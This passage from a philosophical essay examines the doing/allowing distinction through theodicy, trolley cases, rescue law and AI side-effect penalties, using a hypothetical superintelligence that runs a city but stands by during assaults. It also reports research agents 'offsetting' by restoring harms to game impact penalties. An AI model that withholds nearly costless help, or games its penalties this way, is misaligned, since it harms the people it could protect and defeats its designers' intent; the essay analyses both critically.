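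Lim also considers the idea that an agent does what it causes and allows what it merely fails to prevent, but he objects that philosophers disagree about what causation is. Andrew Loke (2018), in *On the Doing-Allowing Distinction and the Problem of Evil*, replies that this disagreement doesn't show that there is no line to draw. He draws one using agent causation, a theory on which free agents originate their own free actions. An agent does a harm if it originates the series of events that leads to the harm, and allows the harm if it neither originates that series nor prevents the harm. Someone who goes on holiday without watering the houseplants doesn't originate the events that kill them, so she allows their deaths.

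On Loke's view, a murder likewise starts with the murderer's free choice, and God allows it even if he knew it was coming. Loke follows the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, who held that God has "middle knowledge" of what each person would freely do in any circumstances. On this account, God can place people in circumstances and rely on their choices without making the choices for them. Lim defends the view that God actively brings about everything that happens. Loke objects that this would make God the originator of evil intentions, including those of both cousins in Rachels's bath example, the one who drowns a child and the one who watches a child drown.

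On Loke's test, God merely allows harm only if a free choice starts a new series, cutting off the one that began with creation. But then a free choice would also cut off the contribution of anyone who acted before it. Suppose the superintelligence unlocks a woman's front door for a man it knows will attack her. The attack starts with his free choice, so on this reading the superintelligence only allows it. Woollard's account more plausibly implies that the superintelligence does harm, because the door was her own protection.

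### Kulesa's definitions

Kulesa tries to define "bringing about" and "allowing" by asking what would have happened if God had acted differently. In his first version, God brings about an event through an action if he performs the action, the event occurs, and it would not have occurred without an action of that kind. God allows an event if it occurs, he performs none of the actions that would have been enough to prevent it, and it would not have occurred if he had performed one. For example, God brought about the parting of the Red Sea if he acted, the sea parted, and it would not have parted otherwise.

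This version implies that God brings about everything. Suzy, for example, would not have thrown a rock at Billy if God had not created the universe. Kulesa, who credits the objection to Sen, responds by adding a third clause to each definition, so that God brings about an event only if he intends it and allows an event only if he does not. God created Suzy without intending her to hurt Billy, so he allowed her to.

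He then uses a distinction from Frances Kamm to narrow what "intend" means. God "a-intends" an event if he acts in order to obtain it, as when he sent the plagues so that the Egyptians' pain would free the Israelites. God "b-intends" an event if he acts partly because he can make use of it, without aiming at it. For example, God might have set up the laws of nature for other reasons, foreseeing that a man would be paralysed and that Jesus would heal him at the pool of Bethesda. Only a-intending counts in the third clause.

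Kulesa accepts that human beings can bring about things they don't intend. If a drone aimed at a terrorist group kills civilians nearby, the military has brought about their deaths without intending them. He treats God differently because if God could bring about things he doesn't intend, he might bring about evil, and theists want to rule this out. That gives theists a reason to want God to bring about only what he intends, but it is not much evidence that he does.

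A reviewer of the article raised another case, in which God wants a mountain and doesn't care how tall it is. He triggers a movement in the earth's crust, foreseeing a particular height, and seems to have brought about that height without intending it. Kulesa answers that God intends a mountain of some height within a range, and so brings about whichever height results. But the same reasoning applies to Suzy. On the free will defence, God wants people to choose freely, and any choice she makes satisfies that intention. If intending a range of heights is enough for bringing about the actual height, intending a range of choices should be enough for bringing about the throw. Kulesa could say that God intends only Suzy's freedom and not the range of choices, but he could equally say that God intends only the mountain and not a range of heights.

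The third clause is also the only one that can distinguish what God brings about from what he allows. Everything that happens depends on God's having created the world, so every event meets the first two conditions for being something he brings about. An omnipotent God could also have prevented any event, so every event meets the first two conditions for being something he allows. The third clause concerns whether God aimed at the event, which is the distinction between intended and foreseen harm that the doctrine of double effect relies on. Normally an agent can allow a harm that he intends, but on Kulesa's definitions, a God who let a child drown because he wanted the child dead would not have allowed the death.

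Theists may not mind, since they don't think that God aims at evil. But their claim that God merely allows evil then adds nothing to the claim that he doesn't intend it. The definitions also don't work for a superintelligence, although Kulesa never suggests that they should. By these definitions, a superintelligence that unintentionally ran over a pedestrian on its way to a fire would merely have allowed the death. If it stood by during the assaults because it wanted them to happen, it would have neither allowed them, because it intended them, nor brought them about, because they didn't depend on any action of its own.

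### No substitutes for an omnipotent agent

Kulesa's definitions avoid the problem of pre-emption, where a substitute stands ready to do the harm, as Hans does in Howard-Snyder's example of the torturer Franz. Kulesa adapts the example to test his definition of allowing. Franz now thinks that what the Nazis are doing is wrong, but he is too cowardly to stop Hans from beating a prisoner. If Franz had tried, another Nazi would have stopped him and the beating would have continued. The definition implies that Franz did not allow the beating, which Kulesa thinks is the wrong result. That result is less odd than he suggests, because people are usually understood to allow only what they could have prevented.

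Nobody can stop an omnipotent God from preventing an event. If God acts to stop a tree from falling, the tree cannot fall. Nothing else can allow an event in God's place either, since an event that God doesn't allow cannot happen.

In one of two harder cases Kulesa considers, God lets a tree dry out and fall by withholding rain, but if he had sent rain, he would have felled the tree some other way. Kulesa replies that we should imagine God sending rain with everything else as close as possible to how it actually is. Since God allowed the tree to fall, he wasn't aiming at its fall. He wouldn't be aiming at it in the closest situation where he sends rain either, so he would not have felled it.

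The other case comes from Augustine's story of stealing pears. God might have appeared to Augustine in a dream and told him not to, and Augustine might have stolen them anyway. Kulesa replies that a God with middle knowledge would have known that the dream would fail, so sending it would not have counted as acting to prevent the theft. He grants that middle knowledge is controversial, but he doesn't seem to need it, because his definition covers only actions that are enough to prevent the event, and a dream that Augustine can ignore is not enough.

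The argument about pre-emption seems sound, and it applies to the city to the extent that the superintelligence can stop every assault. The more powerful an agent is, the easier it is to show that it at least allowed a harm, because it could have prevented anything within its reach. The harder question is whether it did more than allow the harm.

### Producing events and keeping things going

Whether God can merely allow harm depends on how he is related to ordinary causes. Occasionalism is the view that God directly produces every event, so when fire touches cotton, God burns the cotton. On a rival view, mere conservationism, God keeps things in existence and those things cause events themselves. Alvin Plantinga has defended occasionalism against the complaint that it makes God the direct cause of suffering, arguing that causing suffering indirectly is no better. In the weaker version he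 discusses, people cause their own decisions, and God causes the movements of their limbs and of any bullets they fire.

Shea and Ragland (2017), in *God, evil, and occasionalism*, reply that the doctrine of doing and allowing explains the difference. As Kulesa quotes them, an occasionalist can't claim that God "truly permits suffering", because under occasionalism God produces it himself. A mere conservationist can say that people produce it and God permits it.

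Kulesa also cites a rejoinder by Sen, who denies that Shea and Ragland have a workable distinction to use. A God who conserves a disease supplies its power to kill, which someone who lets a patient die does not normally do. Foot's account counts sustaining a harmful sequence as doing harm. Bennett's test also points to doing, because God had endless other options that would not have led to the suffering. A human parallel is a killer who is too ill to live unaided and relies on a provider for life support, food, a gun and a driver. The provider condemns the murder but supplies everything the killer asks for because he values free choice. Few people would say that he merely allowed the murder.

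This parallel may be unfair to the conservationist, because the provider supplies a gun and a driver for one particular murder. A power company doesn't harm people who are mugged under its street lamps, and probably wouldn't even if it knew about a mugging in advance and left the lamps on. If the company drove the mugger to his victim, it would be much harder to say that it only allowed the attack. Similarly, the superintelligence doesn't become the source of an assault by running the traffic lights for everybody, but it might if it drives a particular passenger to a house where it foresees that he will attack someone.

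Theists must also show that mere conservationism is available to them. Moad (2018), in *Divine Conservation, Concurrence, and Occasionalism*, argues that if God conserves the world, his power must be immediately at work in every natural event. This leaves only occasionalism and concurrentism, the view that God and created things produce each effect together. A superintelligence doesn't face this problem, because it doesn't keep attackers in existence.

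### What counts as doing nothing for a machine?

Computer scientists ran into a practical version of Lim's problem when they tried to stop AI agents from causing side effects. A robot that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly may break a vase that stands in the way. Nobody can list everything it should leave alone, so researchers proposed penalising it for changing the world. They then had to decide what to compare the changed world with. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

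$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s'$ is the baseline state used for comparison. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues measure this distance by how much harder it has become, on average, to reach other states. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead measure how much the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals has changed.

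One baseline is the state in which the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it touches the dish. With this baseline and either of the two measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. This baseline penalizes the agent equally for changes it makes and changes it fails to prevent, so it does not distinguish doing from allowing.

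The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so with this baseline the agent has no reason to interfere. In another simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting.

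The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues also used, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it has no reason to put the vase back. If it puts a vase on the belt, the harm comes later and a comparison of the immediate states would miss it, so Krakovna and colleagues also compare how the two situations would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. This baseline avoided both problems in their experiments, but the experiments used small grid worlds, and the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

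The inaction baseline resembles imagining that the agent had never existed. The stepwise baseline resembles Donagan's trance and has the same weakness. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as being switched off for one step. A self-driving car that did nothing on a winding road would crash and spill the coffee inside, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but find it hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, note that the problem arises for any task that is dangerous to interrupt.

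*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks within reach, without giving it a reason to interfere. More recent work has mostly built on the earlier penalties instead. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, partly because inaction then incurs no penalty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes low impact one of five separate objectives and ranks it above the task itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty as the system runs. Under a stepwise penalty, the superintelligence in the city would not be penalized for leaving an assault alone and might be penalized for stopping it.

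Other recent work lets people choose the default. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) measures side effects against a null action that a contract can identify. It fixes a safe default in advance, which is the action that serves the same purpose with the fewest external commitments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent with one that hands every decision to a human. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a benchmark for bias towards omission, defines inaction as not changing a "default trajectory". By this definition, if a friend will euthanise an injured deer unless someone stops him, an agent that doesn't stop him is inactive, even though the deer dies.

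Measuring the harm done by an agent with many options requires choosing a baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI system's decision relative to a baseline decision. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing options in pairs can fail to give a consistent ranking. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. They recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which doesn't require asking what would have happened to the patient under another treatment.

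An always-active machine can merely allow harm, given a default, but people partly decide what the default is. If the default is that the superintelligence only runs the traffic lights, it leaves things as they are when it ignores an assault. If the default is that it patrols the streets, ignoring an assault is a departure. For a similar reason, Foot's actor counts as spoiling the performance by staying at home. But there must be limits on what people can choose as the default, or a company could make running people over the default for its cars and describe each death as something the car allowed. Blair's bomb case raises the same worry for Woollard.

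### When the agent helped to create the danger

The stepwise baseline also resets at every step. Once an agent has been penalized for putting a vase on the belt, it can let the vase fall without further penalty, because by then the vase would fall anyway. Philosophers call the human version of this case "letting oneself do harm."

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent poisons a teapot one morning, and the man who drinks from it every afternoon will die unless she warns him. Hanna points out that if the agent kept quiet in the afternoon, she would be failing to prevent her earlier act from becoming a killing, but her silence would not itself be a killing. In a related example from Persson, someone with a finger on a trigger feels the finger start to spasm, and a man will die unless she suppresses the spasm.

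Hanna thinks that letting oneself do harm falls between doing and allowing. Someone who can save either one person or five should normally save the five. But if someone has poisoned another person's tea and can either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must warn the victim, so keeping quiet is harder to justify than ordinary allowing. Suppose instead that five people are about to drink the poisoned tea, and she can warn them only by driving over an innocent person lying unconscious on a narrow mountain path. She may not do it. If keeping quiet were equivalent to killing the five, she would be choosing between killing one and killing five, and she should drive on.

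Persson doubts that anyone can justify this middle position, because it gives special importance both to what an agent is doing now and to her own conduct rather than other people's. He finds it mysterious that the present should matter so much, and he thinks special concern about one's own rights violations is self-indulgent. The charge of self-indulgence seems unfair to the poisoner. The man with the teapot is in danger because of her, so he can reasonably expect more from her than from a passer-by, however she feels about her own conduct.

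Unruh argues that such cases are less contrived than they look, because they belong to a larger class in which an agent contributes to a harm in more than one way. Her example is people deciding whether to limit the climate change that their own past emissions will cause.

A superintelligence that has run a city for years could easily be in this position. Suppose it patrolled the streets, the city dismissed half its police officers as a result, and the superintelligence then stopped patrolling. It still isn't the source of each assault, but it has helped make the streets dangerous, and it has more reason to intervene than a newcomer with the same powers. Unlike the poisoner, the superintelligence didn't mean to kill anyone, but someone who had poisoned the tea by accident would surely also have to warn the man.

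Offsetting looks much better here than it did with the vase. The poisoner who warns her victim returns the world to roughly how it would have been without her, and the inaction baseline would reward this. Naiff and Goel agree that some offsetting is desirable, since a robot that opens a door on its way to fetch groceries should close it again. But they warn that reversing changes made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. If the city has since hired new officers, the superintelligence might do more harm than good by taking over the patrols again.

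Almost everything an agent does slightly changes who meets whom, and some of these changes lead to harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mogensen and MacAskill argue that the doctrine of doing and allowing therefore tells us to be as passive as possible, to avoid doing harm that we can't foresee. Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour increases somebody's risk as judged in advance, which a walk to the shops usually doesn't. But this reply would not help a superintelligence that foresaw that changing the timing of a traffic light would make a commuter miss her bus and meet an attacker. If it predicted the movements of everyone in the city well enough, it would know about many such dangers, and its own routine work would have contributed to them.

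## What remains of the difference when prevention costs almost nothing?

Even if the superintelligence in the city only allows the assaults, its conduct might be as bad as committing them. The philosopher James Rachels made the best-known case for this view. In 1973 the American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing but accepted that a patient or his family could decide to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Rachels (1975) replied in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, so doctors should not base a policy on it.

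His main argument compares two men. Smith will inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies. One evening he sneaks into the bathroom, drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he walks in, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the child's head back under if he has to, and the child drowns without his help.

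Rachels thinks Jones behaved no better than Smith. If letting someone die were less bad in itself, "I only let him die" would be at least a partial defence for Jones, and Rachels thinks it isn't one. He argues that people believe killing is worse because the killings they read about are mostly terrible crimes, while the cases of letting die they hear about mostly involve doctors acting out of kindness, so they mistake a difference in motive for a difference between killing and letting die.

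Rachels's examples from medicine are less useful here, because the doctrine of doing and allowing is about harm, and the doctor may not be harming the patient. A man dying of throat cancer, in pain that no drug can relieve, may suffer longer if his doctor withholds treatment than if she gives him a lethal injection. But Rachels himself points out that anyone who favours letting this man die has already decided that his death is no greater an evil than his continued life.

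Jones could have saved the drowning child by lifting him out of the bath. He would have missed an inheritance, but he stood to gain it only through the child's death, and nobody would accept that loss as an excuse. Jones is therefore about as close as a human being comes to an agent that can prevent a death without giving anything up. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could not excuse its failure to prevent assaults in a city by saying that they were making the city more eager for its protection.

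### Replies to Rachels

Scott Hill argues that the two cases are not properly matched. Jones can either kill the child or let him die, but Smith cannot let his cousin die because the cousin is in no danger. Hill therefore adds a man who finds the child already drowning and chooses to kill him with his own hands rather than let the accident kill him. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

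Zak Kopeikin answered with a pair of cases in which the killer has no preference between killing and letting die. Each man finds his cousin unconscious in the water and tosses a coin to decide whether to hold him under or just watch. The coins land differently, so one man drowns his cousin and the other watches his cousin drown. The two men seem equally bad. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, shares this intuition but does not trust it, because drawing attention to luck tends to hide moral differences. Two drunk drivers who mount the same kerb can start to look equally guilty once we notice that only chance put a family on the pavement in front of one of them. Attention to the coin toss would make the two men seem equally bad even if killing were worse, so Hill concludes that the coin cases cannot settle whether it is.

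Hill's own case has a weakness too, because we may be reacting to how unusually vicious someone seems who insists on killing a dying child. Hill asks why preferring to kill should be vicious unless killing is worse. He compares it with insisting on wearing a green T-shirt to commit a murder, which makes the murder no worse. A cleaner case, which he takes from Graham Oddie, involves no vicious motive. A runaway trolley with one passenger is about to crash into an empty one. You can do nothing, or switch it to another track, where it will hit a brick wall and kill him. Switching seems worse, although the passenger dies violently either way and you gain nothing. If that is right, some difference between doing and allowing remains even when the agent has no costs at all. But nobody could have saved this passenger, whereas the superintelligence could save everyone it leaves to be attacked.

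Frances Kamm compares Smith and Jones by asking what it would be permissible to do to each of them afterwards. Suppose killing the culprit would bring the child back to life. Kamm thinks we may kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones. Someone who agrees with Rachels could answer that we may kill both, and it is hard to be confident about so strange a case. Even if Kamm is right, Jones could still face serious consequences. Burri and Christie (2019), in *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, argue that if someone culpably fails to give help, it can become permissible to impose significant costs on her, even when her original duty to help was not very demanding.

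Shelly Kagan's reply would stand even if Smith and Jones were equally bad. Rachels infers from this pair that killing is in general no worse than letting die, which assumes that a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair of cases that vary only in that factor. Kagan traces this to what he calls the Additive Assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate contributions of each factor. He asks why we should add the contributions when we could, for instance, multiply them. If two factors multiply, one of them makes no difference whenever the other is zero. He also observes that one could construct an equally well-matched pair in which the killing seems far worse, and the same inference would then lead to the opposite conclusion. The reply carries some added weight because Kagan himself rejects the doctrine.

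Quinn thinks that people who use examples like the bathtub against the doctrine misunderstand it, because it is mainly about justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares a police officer and an ordinary citizen who each enter your house without your consent. The officer's entry is easier to justify, since a good enough reason to search will do. But if neither has any justification, the officer's break-in is, if anything, worse. Quinn explains that blame for violating a right depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily other considerations can override the right. Similarly, killing may need a much stronger justification than letting die, even though an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad.

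This seems the best of the four replies. It explains why Jones can't defend himself by saying "I only let him die". That fact lowers the standard of justification he has to meet, but he has no justification to offer. A superintelligence in Jones's position would have no defence either. The bathtub case may be weak evidence even for this, though. Trammell, cited in the encyclopedia's notes, suggested in 1975 that the men's malice is so overwhelming that our intuitions can't detect any smaller difference between the cases. The superintelligence may have no malice, so its inaction might look milder than Jones's. But a man without malice who left a child face down in the bath because he couldn't be bothered to bend down would still have no justification.

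### How much must an agent give up?

If the doctrine is about justification, we can express it as a limit on what an agent must sacrifice. Barry and Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty*, distinguish the *required* cost, which is what a person has a responsibility to bear for some purpose, from the *necessary* cost, which is what achieving the purpose would in fact take. The person must act only if the necessary cost is no greater than the required cost. For a harm $h$ and a necessary cost $c$ to the agent, the agent therefore has to avoid or prevent the harm when

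$$c \le T(h)$$

where $T(h)$ is the required cost. The doctrine implies that $T$ is higher for avoiding doing a harm than for preventing the same harm. With enabling harm in between, where Barry and Øverland put it, the order is

$$T_{\text{do}}(h) > T_{\text{enable}}(h) > T_{\text{allow}}(h) > 0$$

Nobody can measure these limits precisely, but made-up numbers can illustrate how they work. Suppose the harm is one person's death, and the agent's own death counts as a cost of 1,000. Most defenders of the doctrine think one may not kill an innocent bystander even to save one's own life, so $T_{\text{do}}$ must exceed 1,000. Say it is 2,000, $T_{\text{enable}}$ is 400 and $T_{\text{allow}}$ is 100. These figures fit Woollard's answers about what one must give up to save a child from a pond.

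| Cost to the agent | May it let the person die? | May it remove a barrier that protects the person? | May it kill the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own death (1,000) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permanent major injury (300) | Yes | No | No |
| Broken legs (50) | No | No | No |
| Ruined suit (1) | No | No | No |
| Nothing (0) | No | No | No |

The three answers differ only in the top two rows. As the cost falls, the agent first loses its excuse for removing the barrier and then its excuse for letting the person die. Once the cost has fallen to 50, the agent may do none of the three. The limits stay the same, and an agent must still accept up to twenty times as much cost to avoid killing as to save a life. But this difference changes what the agent may do only when the cost lies between the two limits, and a cost of zero never does.

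Woollard writes that doing harm is ordinarily forbidden even if all the alternatives are costly, while allowing harm is ordinarily permissible if they are. When preventing the harm costs the agent almost nothing, the doctrine therefore no longer gives the agent permission to stand by. Her reason for that permission is that other people's needs should not take over what belongs to the agent, and this has little force when helping would take almost nothing from the agent.

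The limits also vary with the size of the harm. For a bruise, $T_{\text{allow}}$ might be 0.1, and a person need not ruin a suit to save a stranger from one. If preventing the bruise cost a superintelligence a millionth of a unit, that would still be below the limit. So an agent with almost no costs cannot cite cost as an excuse for allowing even small harms, such as stubbed toes and perhaps hurt feelings. Most people would not want a machine to prevent all of these, but their reasons would concern their own lives, not the machine's costs.

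Whether people classify an action as doing harm may also depend on what it would cost the agent to refrain. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, discusses a case in which a cart is rolling downhill towards Bill and Sue takes away a rock that would have stopped it. People disagree about whether Sue does harm. Barry and Øverland report that people are much more inclined to say she does if she knows that Bill will be badly hurt and it would cost her little to leave the rock alone. If she pushes the cart herself, nobody doubts that she does harm, whatever it would cost her to refrain. People may therefore say that an agent does harm when it removes a protection it could have left in place at almost no cost, for example if the superintelligence switches off a street's alarms for no particular reason. That would be evidence about how people use the words,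 but would not show that Sue's relation to the cart depends on what it would cost her to leave the rock in place.

Barry and Øverland explain the ranking through what they call giving rise to cost. As Woollard quotes them, a person does this when "his or her location, movements or agency" results in somebody being harmed. Someone who does or enables a harm normally gives rise to cost, and someone who merely allows it does not. They think doers must bear more than enablers because doers have more control over whether they give rise to cost. This explanation supports a difference in the limits on what each must bear, and that difference remains when the agent's costs fall.

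### A free killing is still a killing

Foot's judge loses nothing himself whether or not he frames the innocent man, so he can't excuse allowing the five deaths by pointing to a personal sacrifice. By the figures in the table, he would have to save the five and would also be forbidden to kill the one. Limits on how much an agent must sacrifice can't resolve this conflict. We also need to know how many other people a killing would have to save to be justified.

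Barry and Øverland hold that a responsibility constrains someone to the extent that she can't justify ignoring it by appealing to the burden on her or to other valuable ends that she could achieve instead. On the ordinary view, a rescuer who can reach only one group may leave one person to die in order to save two. To justify killing one person, the number saved has to be far higher, if any number is enough. If it is 1,000, a judge may not kill one person to save five, and making his choice easier or less burdensome does not change that, because the constraint does not depend on his having something to lose.

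Kamm's version of the trolley problem isolates the constraint against doing harm well. The trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it towards five others. Turning it costs him nothing, and the same number die either way. If doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, he could choose either track, but Kamm thinks he clearly must not turn the trolley. Derek Parfit had used the ordinary trolley case, with one person on the second track, to argue that the direction a threat is already heading is no reason against redirecting it. As Kamm replies, turning the trolley towards one person may be permissible even if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and her version suggests that it is harder to justify.

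The constraint therefore limits what the superintelligence may do to stop the assaults. Suppose it could end a feud that will kill five people by arranging a fatal accident for an innocent relative of the men involved. The constraint would forbid this even though the superintelligence would lose nothing by doing it. But the constraint gives it no reason to leave a door unlocked, or to keep quiet when a warning would be enough.

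Doing harm may also leave an agent owing more afterwards. Barry and Øverland call a responsibility demanding to the extent that someone who fails in it must bear costs to put things right. If you break an innocent person's leg, you may owe him a great deal, but if you are rude to him, an apology will usually do. People also ordinarily think that someone who severely harms an innocent person owes more to that victim than to others in the same condition. Whether someone who failed to prevent the harm owes this special debt is more controversial, and so is whether others may use force against him. Barry and Øverland answer yes to both for duties of assistance. They argue that repeated failure to help can greatly increase the cost a person must bear, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responding to Global Poverty* describes this cost as rising with each failure. On this view, a bystander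 who has repeatedly refused to help can no longer appeal to the modest limit that first applied to him. The superintelligence would never have reached that limit, so raising it doesn't affect whether the superintelligence must prevent the next assault. But its past failures might greatly increase what it owes to the people already hurt, such as medical care.

### Many small costs

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who passes a small child drowning in a pond ought to wade in, and that affluent people have the same duty to help the distant poor. *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* quotes his principle that if we can prevent something very bad "without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. For Singer, the distance between the donor and the child makes no difference. A *Study Guide* to his article explains that, on his argument, most of us must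 live much more frugally, because we could do so without giving up anything morally significant and could use the savings to prevent several early deaths.

Barry and Øverland (2011), in *How Much for the Child?*, reject a principle this strong. They hold that people generally don't have to bear more than a moderate cost even to save a child right in front of them, though in certain cases much more is required. They agree with Singer that one must save the child in the pond, because wet clothes are below both limits. They begin to disagree with him when there are many ponds, each with a child to save.

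Suppose each rescue requires a sacrifice of 1 on the scale above and the limit is 100. If the limit applies to each rescue separately, the next one is always required, and after 1,000 rescues the agent has given up the equivalent of his own life. If the limit applies to the running total, the agent may stop after 100 rescues. Both answers are hard to accept. The first could require him to spend every day at the pond, leaving him no life of his own, and the second would permit him to let the hundred-and-first child drown to save a suit.

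In an example that uses real prices, Hill describes someone who spends $3,400 over four years (less than $2.50 a day) on video games, fancy beer, dental work, internet service and books for his children, when the same money would have saved a child's life. Hill thinks this is permissible, but that it would be impermissible to get the same goods by pressing buttons that cause a child to die. The second judgment is easy to accept, but the first is harder to reconcile with Woollard's view that one must give up a meeting worth £10,000, considerably more than $3,400, to save the child in the pond. Someone who agrees with both Hill and Woollard would have to say that distance matters, or that the donor could face the same demand again tomorrow while the man at the pond probably won't.

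The possibility of repeated demands is a serious excuse for a human being, whose time and money run out quickly. It could in principle excuse a superintelligence too. Suppose that preventing every assault in the city takes a hundred-thousandth of its capacity. Doing the same in ten thousand cities of that size would take a tenth. If there were ten equally demanding kinds of harm, including assaults, fires, falls and strokes, preventing them all in those cities would take its whole capacity. Before that point, the total burden would stop being negligible, provided that using its capacity burdens it at all.

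But this kind of excuse applies only once the sacrifice becomes too great. A doctor who can't treat everybody in a famine may stop when she is exhausted, but knowing that she will eventually have to stop doesn't justify staying home from the first day. The superintelligence has announced that it will prevent no assaults, though it could prevent all of the city's with a hundred-thousandth of its capacity. It might say that it is using all its capacity to cure diseases and can't spare any. Prevention would then take capacity away from patients, and the superintelligence would have to show that they really need that hundred-thousandth.

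### Costs to other people

An agent has no right to disregard a loss that falls on patients or citizens, just as the rescuer had no right to give away Fred's and Frieda's lives. If the superintelligence stands by because intervening would take away citizens' privacy, it can't set that reason aside as an act of generosity. Intervening is wrong if the reason is strong enough, and standing by is wrong if it is too weak, so the superintelligence is not morally free to choose between them.

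A reason of this kind also has to be weighed against what happens to the victims. Suppose the city has a million residents and 10,000 serious assaults a year, and preventing them means watching everyone constantly. Each resident gives up some privacy and avoids, on average, a one-in-a-hundred chance of being seriously assaulted that year. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept that trade. People who live with a violent partner face a far higher risk than average and have more to gain, while someone who lives alone on a quiet street may have little reason to accept it. Making prevention easier for the superintelligence would not settle their disagreement.

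Some ways of preventing harm might also violate the constraint against doing harm. If the superintelligence locks an innocent man in his flat because it wrongly predicts that he will attack his neighbour, it harms him. On the doctrine, preventing an equal harm to somebody else would not justify this. A high rate of mistakes would therefore be a stronger objection to locking people in than it would be if we only counted the people helped and hurt. It would be a much weaker objection to sending the neighbour a warning, which she could ignore.

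The privacy objection is weaker than it looks in this city, because the superintelligence already has access to the cameras and sees each assault coming. The citizens have lost much of their privacy before it decides whether to act. Acting on what it sees could still make things worse, since people may mind being watched much more when the watcher can interfere. But an objection to being watched is a reason to turn off the cameras, which is different from a reason to leave them on and do nothing.

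Dependence is a more serious worry, since the city would be in trouble whenever the machine failed. This might justify handing some of the work back to the police or preventing only the gravest attacks, but it is hard to see how it could justify leaving a woman to be killed when a single message would save her. People who would rather not depend on a superintelligence for small things can consistently want it to call an ambulance. None of these considerations implies that the victim's death is acceptable because the agent merely allowed it.

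### Duties of rescue in law

Several legal systems require people to attempt an easy rescue, and their statutes distinguish the rescuer's costs from other people's. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger when he could do so, himself or by calling for help, without risk to himself or to third parties. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, rising to seven years and €100,000 if the victim is under fifteen. The same article applies to anyone who deliberately fails to prevent a serious crime, or an offence against someone's bodily integrity, when he could do so by immediate action and without such risk. If the superintelligence were a person under French law, this would closely describe its conduct.

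Section 323c of the German Criminal Code requires people to help in accidents, common danger and emergencies when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them in the circumstances, in particular if they can help without considerable danger to themselves and without violating other important duties. The penalty is up to one year in prison or a fine. Vermont requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance if they can do so without danger to themselves and without interfering with important duties to others, unless others are already helping. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $100.

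These laws demand fairly little of rescuers. None requires a rescuer to run a serious risk, and the Vermont penalty is smaller than many parking fines. They also punish failing to rescue much less severely than killing. In France, Smith would face life imprisonment for murdering a child under fifteen. If a court treated Jones's standing by as a failure to assist, he would face at most seven years, although he could have saved the child with almost no effort. Drawing a moral conclusion from this gap would be rash, because legislators have practical reasons for caution. Bystanders panic, there may be dozens of them, and a prosecutor will often struggle to prove what each of them knew. Few of these difficulties would arise with a superintelligence that kept records of what it foresaw.

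Under the common law of England and most American states, nobody has a general duty to rescue a stranger, however easy the rescue. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a man who had taunted a business visitor into jumping into a deep trench of water, then left him to drown, had no legal duty to pull him out. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan appeals to this tradition in a dispute with the philosopher Matt Zwolinski about Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond. Zwolinski thinks that anyone who walks past the child without a very good excuse acts quite wrongly, and so violates a duty. Caplan distinguishes having a duty to do something from its being wrong not to do it. That distinction may explain why the law would not punish the passer-by, but it does not make walking past any less wrong.

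Common-law courts recognise duties to act in special relationships, such as a parent's towards a child, and states may have duties to protect people that ordinary bystanders lack. Courts also recognise some duties in people who have created a danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man in England fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room without calling for help. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but he was guilty because he left it to burn once he knew about it, when he could have called for help with almost no effort or risk to himself.

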